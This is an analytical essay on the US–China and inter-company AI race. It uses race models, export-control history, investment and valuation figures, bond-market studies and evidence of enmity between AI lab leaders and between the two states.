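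None of this is legally binding. Gan quotes the accord as leaving open whether "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

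A government that feared losing to China could easily accept such terms. In Gan's model, the accord barely changes what labs gain from speeding up. If the accord's audits made safety research more productive, labs would race faster, undoing 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

The accord's title is also poor evidence that the United States is pursuing superintelligence in the usual sense. On the day he signed it, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Xi Jinping, China's president, had agreed to use the term too. Mentions of superintelligence in official documents will therefore increase suddenly because the vocabulary changed.

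### What does Beijing want?

Long before ChatGPT, the Chinese government's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The AI Plus programme, which the government expanded in August 2025, focuses more on the use of AI. It aims for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

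Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, and are not aiming for AGI. He describes China as running several races at once, in efficient models, adoption and robots. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which makes them popular with developers abroad but also helps competitors.

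Chan was speaking at a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". His audience would have welcomed a more alarming account, so he had little reason to play down China's ambitions.

Other evidence suggests Chinese interest in AGI. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving it, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that such talk was spreading in China, although they think China does not yet appear to be racing. In April 2023, China's Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators can render this as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and their choice greatly changes how the policy sounds.

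William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, researchers at Georgetown University, have long argued that China is pursuing AGI by routes that Western observers overlook, including robots and brain-inspired research. If they are right, the robotics programmes that Chan treats as evidence of practical aims could also serve the pursuit of AGI. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

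China's treatment of Nvidia supports Chan's view. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing may have feared hidden surveillance features or wanted leverage in negotiations, but it accepted less computing power now in return for independence later.

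Chinese regulation is harder to interpret. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and data, and many must pass a security assessment. The government seems to put control ahead of speed, but the rules do little to slow the training of frontier models, because the final version was milder than the draft and exempted research that companies do not offer to the public.

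China also launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. These proposals show that Beijing wants influence over global AI rules, and they emphasise access to technology for developing countries. They would not require China to slow down, so a country in a race could have made them too.

### Spending, compute and chips

The two countries' investment levels differ too much to say simply that each matches the other. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to figures Chan cites, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years comes to less than $18 billion a year, about a ninth of that average. The comparison is rough because it leaves out other Chinese companies and state funds, and because the US companies do not spend all of this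 money on frontier AI.

Chan concludes that the United States would have a decisive advantage if compute alone decided the race. Yet Chinese models trail by only months. He attributes the small gap to more efficient methods, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and training on US models' answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to stop others from training on their models' answers. Their cooperation seems to reflect enmity towards foreign rivals, but all three also have a commercial motive, because they lose customers when others copy their models.

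A shortage of compute also weakens the evidence about China's aims. In some patent-race models, a competitor that falls too far behind gives up, and may then turn to markets where it can win. China's interest in robots and cheap models could therefore come from a preference for practical uses or from an inability to compete at the frontier. Chan names both causes. The two causes would lead to different behaviour only if the shortage ended.

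China's chip programme is the clearest case of one country responding to the other. China founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 it set out to lead the industry by 2030. But Chan reports that the US restrictions of the first Trump administration and of 2022 and 2023 shocked the Chinese government and made self-sufficiency a priority. He compares the programme to the Manhattan Project. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025 Chinese companies had 41%, and Huawei accounted for about half of that share.

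This is strong evidence of action and reaction, but not necessarily of a race to AGI, since any country that lost access to an important foreign supplier would look for a replacement. China's response also complicates prediction 1, because China accelerated its chip industry after losing access to US technology, and US progress in AI may have played no part in that decision.

The United States and China mostly lack the secrecy we would expect in a race between states. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has the level of secrecy and technology control that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese companies publish model weights with detailed technical reports, and private US companies sell access to frontier models to customers around the world. China could hide a government programme, but its best-known developers are doing little to hide what they have learned.

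### Agreements between the rivals

The two governments have also made promises together. Both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and a year later Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in May 2026 that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

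In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Their leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

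These agreements leave both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 because both wanted to avoid an accidental war, and they kept building missiles. A channel for AI incidents could work the same way during a race. The promise about military decisions is also hard to check, since a weapon that requires human approval can look just like one that doesn't.

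At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). We would expect Trump's position from a leader who thinks he is winning a race. But he has also withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, so his dislike of international commitments goes well beyond AI.

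### Trade, lobbying and domestic politics

Trade explains some of the loosening of export controls better than a race does. At a meeting with Trump in South Korea on 30 October 2025, Xi agreed to lift China's restrictions on rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products, and to stop retaliating against US chipmakers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists these concessions. In return, the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. It announced the H200 sales less than six weeks after the meeting. A government that believed a decisive advantage depended on chips would have been reluctant to bargain over who could buy them.

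Trade explains the November 2026 rule less well, because the Commerce Department tightened controls three days before Trump met Xi. The Wall Street Journal linked the timing to a scandal around Jensen Huang, who had argued for selling chips to China. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after revelations that included a relationship with an employee of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys many Nvidia chips. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether foreign companies diverted such chips to China. House Democrats asked for records of the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

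Controls tightened soon after the industry's best-known advocate lost his position, which suggests that lobbying had held the rule back. But this is a single case, and officials had been working on the rule for some time. They may have waited until after the midterm elections, or been responding to Kimi K3, which had appeared four months earlier. The administration was also divided, as Bessent had challenged Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in a meeting that month.

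None of these explanations accounts for the whole policy. Nvidia's lobbying helps explain why the government loosened the controls, but not why it imposed them at a cost to Nvidia. Trade bargaining helps explain what the United States gave up in 2025, but not why it had singled out China's access to advanced chips. Rivalry with China best explains why the controls exist, while commercial and political pressures better explain how strict they are at any given time.

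### Can talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that the idea of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which gains when politicians fear that regulation or low investment would let China win. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. But some people who warn of a race sincerely believe in it, and an argument can be correct even if it benefits the person making it.

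RAND's model shows how such talk could be self-fulfilling. In its earlier example, a country that accelerates gains 2 from its better odds of winning. Suppose both countries also lose 3 if either or both accelerate. If China stays cautious, the United States loses a net 1 by accelerating. If China accelerates, the United States loses the 3 anyway, so it gains 2 by accelerating too. If p is the probability that China will accelerate, the United States' expected gain from accelerating is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive when p exceeds one third.

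If industry lobbying raises US leaders' estimate of p from 20% to 40%, they will accelerate even though nothing in China has changed. China will then do better by accelerating too, and the lobbyists will appear to have been right. Expectations have the same effect in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region.

American talk of a race could plausibly change China's plans, but the evidence for this is indirect. China's chip drive shows that US policy can provoke a Chinese response, but the United States had restricted exports as well as talking about a race. To isolate the effect of talk, researchers would need Chinese documents showing that officials changed their plans because of American statements.

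The main reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that nobody can verify China's intentions. A government that secretly sought AGI would also talk in public about factories and hospitals, and one that does not seek AGI today could start next year. In the example above, an American official who knows only that p is between 20% and 50% cannot tell which choice is better, and may decide to accelerate because falling behind seems the worse mistake. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States, whose president has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

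The reply is strong about intentions, but governments can learn a good deal from their rivals' capabilities. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs helped show that it had only a few. Large AI data centres also occupy land, use a lot of power and need chips from a few factories. Rendall and colleagues caution that AI is harder to count than missiles, and that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad already makes the count less reliable.

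For now, the best test of Chan's account is what China would do with many more advanced chips. If the government concentrated them in one or two enormous training runs, it would be hard to maintain that Beijing mainly wants broad economic use of AI. If most of them went to factories, robots and cheap services, those who say China is racing to AGI would have to explain why it didn't use them for that.

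## How large do the competitors think the prize is?

"WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is a claim about the prize for arriving first. Race models mostly predict that a larger prize makes competitors take more risk, but companies don't publish their estimates of it. We can try to infer its size from what companies spend, what investors pay for their shares and what their leaders say. In all of this evidence, though, a large market shared by many companies can look much like a large prize for one winner.

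### What companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. To estimate the prize from this spending, we must assume that companies invest until another dollar only just pays for itself, and decide how much of the expected return depends on coming first.

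Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work out what follows from the first assumption. Investment by the same four companies and Oracle was $155 billion in 2022. It is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026 and may reach $1,090 billion in 2027. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. The investment makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

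Productivity can rise much less than spending because companies have to build the extra capacity quickly. Suppose a company owns equipment worth 100 and replaces 25 of it each year. If it now wants equipment worth 270, it must spend 170 + 25 = 195 in the year it expands, nearly eight times as much as before.

However, the model leaves out rivalry by treating the AI sector as a single investor. Spending caused by fear of a rival would therefore look like confidence in the technology. The model estimates AI's total earnings without separating the first company's from the second's.

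Fear of being left out can justify heavy spending even if there is no prize for coming first. Suppose a company expects to be worth 500 if it has either the best or the second-best AI, and 300 if it has none. It should pay up to 200 to stay in the business. Sundar Pichai gave this kind of defensive reason in July 2024, when he told Alphabet's investors that underinvesting was a much greater risk than overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in a September 2025 interview, but he was worried about being late for superintelligence, which is closer to a belief in a decisive prize.

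Amazon ($220 billion) and Microsoft ($170 billion) account for more than half of the four companies' planned spending, and their chief executives have said they are comfortable with others leading. According to Wachter and Wachter, Amazon's expected spending in 2027 is based partly on capacity it has promised to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can profit whichever of them is ahead.

Between January and October 2026, Amazon raised its spending plan by 10%, while the midpoints of Google's and Meta's plans rose by 11% and 12%. Companies matching each other would make similar increases, but so would companies that all saw demand grow.

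Developers that spend far more than they earn are more clearly betting on the future. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were more than twice its revenue of $4.5 billion. The Chinese developer Z.ai spent nearly 12 times its revenue in the first half of that year, and MiniMax spent about six times its revenue in the first nine months. Z.ai's higher ratio doesn't show that it valued first place most, because it had hardly any sales yet.

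Anthropic's current spending no longer requires a bet on a decisive prize. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, and its adjusted operating margin was 11%, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Someone optimistic about ordinary sales could still have signed those contracts. If revenue doubled every year, the next three years would bring in more than $900 billion, and revenue had just grown by 45% in three months.

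### What investors pay

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June 2026 (Garfinkle, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, 2026). When the company went public on 19 November, it raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and was worth about $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026).

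Investors valued OpenAI lower than the company had hoped. In September they offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set a minimum valuation of $1.4 trillion in September and lowered it because demand was weak.

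To estimate the prize from a company's valuation, we need to know the value of its ordinary business and its chance of winning. Suppose a company is valued at $900 billion, and its ordinary business accounts for $600 billion of that. If the remaining $300 billion is the chance of winning times the prize, a 25% chance implies a prize of $1.2 trillion, and a 5% chance implies $6 trillion.

The calculation also assumes that the company gains nothing extra from AI if it loses. Suppose instead that second place adds $200 billion to the ordinary business. With a 25% chance of winning, first place must then add $600 billion, because 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 200 = 300. The prize, the difference between first and second place, falls from $1.2 trillion to $400 billion.

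Adding up the valuations of rival companies lets us estimate the prize without knowing how the odds of winning are divided between them. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion and OpenAI $1.25 trillion, for a total of $2.75 trillion. If one of them were certain to win everything and neither had any other source of value, the prize would be $2.75 trillion. If there were a 50% chance that someone else would win, it would be $5.5 trillion. Both figures shrink once we subtract the value of the companies' ordinary sales, which are already large.

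Share prices also move too much to support a precise estimate. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 the same day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). If the company had a 25% chance of winning and its ordinary business had not changed, that rise of about $500 billion would mean the prize had grown by $2 trillion in a morning. The shares fell back below $83 within days.

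A share price reflects only what shareholders expect to receive. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company must also balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Investors might therefore expect to receive only part of a decisive prize. A government might also not let any company keep it.

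Share prices are also a poor measure of how likely investors think catastrophe is. Anthropic warned in its registration statement that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But an investor who believes this gains nothing by switching to another company's shares, because those would be worthless after human extinction too. The price of one share relative to another therefore depends on futures in which money still has value.

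### How markets react to new models

Bond prices can help test whether investors take extreme outcomes seriously. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die before they can use their savings. Borrowers must then pay more interest to attract savings, so long-term yields should rise when investors consider either outcome more likely.

Andrews and Farboodi find the opposite in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025; July 2026 version). They study US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the releases, perhaps because outside experts already had access to some of the models.

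Andrews and Farboodi compared these changes with those around randomly chosen dates in the same years, and found that at many maturities they were larger than chance would explain. They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus then moved their expected date for AGI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around releases that brought the forecast forward, and dropping any one, two or three releases did not remove the pattern.

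In their simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. The second figure is twice the first because they assume that yields move two points for each one-point change in expected growth, but only one point for each one-point change in the probability of an extreme outcome.

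Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations for falling yields other than investors expecting slower growth, which would be a strange response to good news about AI progress. AI could enrich people who save most of what they gain, which would increase demand for safe bonds. It could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth.

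Björkegren extended an earlier version of the study to 47 models, 23 with open weights and 24 closed. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the two nearly cancelled out. The difference did not depend on how good a model was or whether it was Chinese. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will receive the gains from AI, which would be directly relevant to the size of the prize. But Andrews and Farboodi report results similar to their earlier ones after adding Meta and DeepSeek, which have both released many open models. The difference between open and closed models may therefore depend on which releases are included.

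Neither bond study can measure the prize, because a government bond pays the same whichever developer wins. The studies are better evidence that investors think AI could change the whole economy, but only if other important news did not systematically coincide with the releases.

Share prices can show more about which companies investors expect to gain. In the study by Borri and colleagues, the companies most exposed to growth in AI use outperformed the least exposed around 29 frontier releases, although the adjusted difference is significant only at the lenient 10% level. The most exposed group extends beyond AI companies. The most exposed large US company was AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, and retail was among the most exposed industries. High-technology companies had an average exposure close to zero, and the chipmaker AMD was among the least exposed.

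This suggests that investors expect many of the gains to go to businesses outside AI development. If they expected the leading developer to capture nearly everything, a better model would be bad news for its customers. But the study does not test this directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares during the period.

### One winner or several?

If only one company can win a fixed prize, better odds for one mean worse odds for the others. With a prize of $1.2 trillion, shifting ten percentage points of the chance of winning from OpenAI to Anthropic would lower OpenAI's value by $120 billion and raise Anthropic's by the same amount. If several companies can prosper, news that AI is more useful than expected should raise the value of all of them.

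Taboga compares how prices moved around the releases of the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.

| Shares or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no figure | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no figure | −1.8% |
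| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |

The fall in Nvidia's share price after DeepSeek released R1 does not fit race models well. If investors had expected US developers to race harder against a closer rival, they should also have expected demand for chips to rise. Instead, they seem to have concluded that cheaper training would reduce it, which turned out to be wrong.

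Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which lost the most after K3, sell similar models and have few other businesses. Taboga argues that Alibaba and the large US companies had more protection because customers buy a whole service, including software, support and legal guarantees, and find it costly to switch. On this view, cheap open models move profits between parts of the industry without giving them all to one company.

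Shortly after launching K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. A 5% chance at the $1.2 trillion prize in the earlier example would alone be worth $60 billion. Investors must have thought that Moonshot's chance of winning was tiny, that the prize was much smaller, or that Moonshot's shareholders could not keep it.

Taboga warns against treating any of these price changes as effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were already revaluing semiconductor shares and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. This news could have hidden or exaggerated a reaction, so the falls don't set an upper limit on the releases' effect. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin. The differences between companies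 are more useful than the overall fall, but other news can also affect companies differently.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that the competition between AI companies for investors' money was unlikely to be winner-take-all, since most institutions would in effect buy all of them. Owning several developers doesn't show that investors expect several winners, because someone who was sure that one company would win, but had no idea which, would do the same.

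Overall, the share prices fit an industry with several profitable companies better than one with a single winner. They don't rule out a small chance of a decisive win, which could be worth a great deal to a developer and still be hard to detect in its price.

### What leaders say

Some leaders have described a much more decisive contest. In a 2023 pitch to investors, reported by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. So far, rivals have repeatedly caught up. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Dario Amodei wrote that a country might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

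Anthropic's registration statement contains a similar idea. According to Mowshowitz, the company's main business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. That could mean losing customers or losing any chance to catch up, and only the second implies a decisive prize.

Other statements suggest there will be several winners, or describe only the size of the market. Sam Altman said in a 2023 podcast interview that he expected many AGIs, so OpenAI did not have to outcompete everyone. Wachter and Wachter cite a forecast by Amodei that the industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. Such spending could support one dominant developer or a dozen competing ones.

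What leaders say also depends on whom they are trying to persuade. A start-up raising money benefits if investors believe that the winner will take everything and that they must invest now. An executive who wants export controls has reason to stress how long a national lead could last. A company worried about antitrust law would rather describe its market as crowded.

The registration statement deserves more weight than the pitch, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But companies list every danger they can think of in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic risks little by warning about losing to rivals. Mowshowitz thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and played down the danger. If he is right, it may have played down the prize as well.

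Private estimates would be better evidence than public statements. A board that approves an $800 billion commitment has probably seen forecasts of what the company would earn if it finished first, second or further behind. The difference between the first-place and second-place forecasts would be close to the prize in a race model. A lawsuit might make such forecasts public.

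## How hostile are the competitors, and how much risk do they see?

In race models, enmity and perceived risk both affect how much danger a competitor will accept in order to win. Enmity is how its leaders feel about a particular rival's victory, and perceived risk is how likely they think a disaster is. A board's private forecasts could show how much more a company expects to earn by finishing first, but they would not show either of these.

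### Why conduct does not reveal enmity

Suppose a developer has a probability p of winning, and cutting corners would raise it by d. Let S be the chance that the race ends safely, whoever wins. The developer values its own safe win at 1, a rival's at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is its enmity. If it cuts no corners, its expected payoff is S(1 − e + pe). Cutting corners changes p to p + d and lowers S. The developer still comes out ahead if the proportional fall in S is smaller than

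de / (1 − e + (p + d)e).

If p is 25% and d is 5 percentage points, a developer with full enmity accepts a relative fall of up to 0.05/0.30, or 16.7%, in the chance of a safe outcome. A developer with an enmity of 0.2 accepts a fall of at most 0.01/0.86, or 1.2%. If the chance of a safe outcome starts at 90%, the first developer would let it drop to 75% and the second to about 89%.

The fall that a developer accepts isn't enough to calculate its enmity. A developer that accepts a fall of 1.2% may have an enmity of 0.2 and expect to gain 5 points, or have full enmity and expect to gain only 0.3 points. Release dates and test reports don't show how much a company thought a shortcut would help.

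Distrust can produce the same conduct without enmity. Suppose a developer thinks its own win would have an 80% chance of being safe, but a rival's only 60%. If its chance of winning rises from 25% to 30%, the overall chance of a safe outcome rises from 65% to 66%. In exchange for the better odds of winning, it would accept a relative fall of up to 1.5% in that 66% chance, which would bring it back to 65%. Enmity is how bad the developer thinks a rival's win would be even if it were safe. Inspections of a rival's safeguards could therefore reduce distrust but would do little about enmity.

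High enmity also doesn't require hatred. Shareholders who would get nothing after either a rival's win or a disaster have an enmity of 1 as far as their shares are concerned, though it should be much lower once they take into account their wish to stay alive.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that all teams had the same enmity towards one another, but noted that it could differ between pairs. It could even exceed 1 if a team would rather see a disaster than see a rival win. They suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Companies and governments have tried or discussed most of these, so we can examine those efforts as well as their pace of development.

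### Between companies

The best-documented hostility is between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. The journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people about the split. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of his Atlantic article by 龙, reports that Amodei considered Altman a two-faced manipulator and that the two men still despise each other.

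After OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a memo that many of Altman's comments were "straight up lies" (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). Altman had earlier called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest". *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* (Hagey) reports that Amodei privately compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product.

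Most of these insults are about honesty and carelessness, so they are better evidence of distrust than of enmity. Hagey also reports that Amodei called a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president "evil", which comes closer to enmity because it concerns what a rival would do with power. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) concludes from Roose's work that Amodei wants to get there before "the reckless" do, though it is unclear whether "the reckless" refers to China or Altman.

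The insults may also be partly commercial. Anthropic's internal name for its brand strategy is the "healthy alternative", so even private attacks on rivals may serve its marketing. Fortune (2026) noted in February that the open sniping was new, and that OpenAI had previously avoided naming Anthropic. Both companies were preparing to go public that year, and according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), each pressed its bankers for information about the other's plans. The tone could therefore have changed even if the companies were no more hostile to each other than before.

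Lawsuits are a poor measure of hostility for the same reason. A company may sue a competitor out of hostility, or because it wants money or a delay. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now controls a rival developer, has been fighting Altman in court since 2024, yet both backed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026.

Staff moves suggest that employees feel less enmity towards rival companies than their leaders do. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked at both. People who thought a rival winning the race safely was almost as bad as extinction would be unlikely to work for that rival, even for more money. But those who move are probably the least hostile employees, and they don't set company policy.

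There have been two attempts to make cooperation possible. OpenAI's charter included a pledge to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. In the model's terms, OpenAI was promising to act as if it had little enmity towards a careful rival. During negotiations over Microsoft's first investment, Amodei wanted to ensure that Microsoft could not veto a takeover of OpenAI, since a takeover was the most likely way to keep the pledge. Altman told him Microsoft would not agree. In late 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, its directors briefly discussed with Amodei a merger with Anthropic under his leadership. According to the Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, this infuriated many OpenAI employees. The directors evidently didn't regard Anthropic's success as a disaster, but Altman was back within days.

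Goldman reports that the two companies have also run safety tests on each other's models. This takes some trust, since a rival could publicise the failures it finds, but much less than sharing model weights or training methods would.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement, which *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) calls rare. The statement disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies restricted access to the findings and promised new safeguards against people using their models to develop attacks. They also brought forward their own switch to safer encryption to the first half of 2027.

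The statement is weak evidence of mutual trust. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes it as part of an effort with the US government to calm fears about encryption. The companies also did not announce that they had shown each other their methods. Even competitors with full enmity would want to prevent a disaster that could hurt them both.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* suggests another reason why they could agree. In the model, two competing labs each have private evidence of danger and decide whether to share it and whether to start a costly safety project. A lab may suspect that its rival is exaggerating a danger to slow it down, and finds a warning most credible when it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses of their own, so neither had to take the other's word that the problem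 was real. Warnings about loss of control will rarely be so easy to confirm.

The evidence shows deep distrust between two chief executives, but it doesn't establish a value for enmity. An enmity of even 0.1 would mean accepting a 10% chance of disaster to turn a rival's safe win into one's own, a risk that someone can find absurd even if they despise the competitor.

### Between the United States and China

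Surveys have measured hostility between the two countries more systematically. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 3,605 American adults whether they saw China as a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. A third chose enemy, down from 42% a year earlier, and 77% had an unfavourable opinion of China. Tsinghua University in Beijing asks Chinese adults to rate other countries on a five-point scale, and the United States has scored well below the middle, although its rating improved in 2025. Chinese respondents may be wary of contradicting the official line.

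Neither survey measures enmity in the race-model sense. An American might call China an enemy because of Taiwan or lost factory jobs, yet much prefer safe Chinese AI to a global catastrophe. Another might call China a competitor but dread the Chinese government controlling the most powerful technology.

The public doesn't decide how fast to develop AI either. In the United States, the attitudes of the president, a few advisers and the heads of frontier developers matter most, and in China those of the Communist Party's top leaders. American voters can punish a president for appearing soft on China, so their views matter indirectly. Foreign policy experts are closer to the decision-makers, but most of those surveyed advise on policy at best.

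Official statements are easier to find but harder to interpret. The 2022 US National Security Strategy described China as the only competitor with both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the power to do so. Chinese officials usually object to defining the relationship by competition. Both governments choose their words for foreign and domestic audiences, as politicians do when they talk of an AI race. The contacts on AI incidents and guardrails in late 2026 are no better a measure of hostility, because even bitter enemies want to avoid accidents.

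Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Suppose a country has an even chance of winning and could raise it to 60% by cutting corners. Under the formula, it would accept a 10% fall in the chance of a safe outcome only if its enmity were at least 0.71. If cutting corners raised its chance of winning by only 5 points, it would not accept that fall even at full enmity, where the limit is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%. Officials could still accept such a risk if they overestimated the gain or expected their rival to be far more careless.

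Company leaders can also hold enmity towards a foreign state. VandeHei reports that Amodei has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped to start the US atomic bomb project because he feared Nazi Germany would build the weapon first. A developer might therefore have fairly low enmity towards a domestic rival and very high enmity towards a foreign government, a difference that a single number for enmity across the whole race would hide.

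### How much danger do people see?

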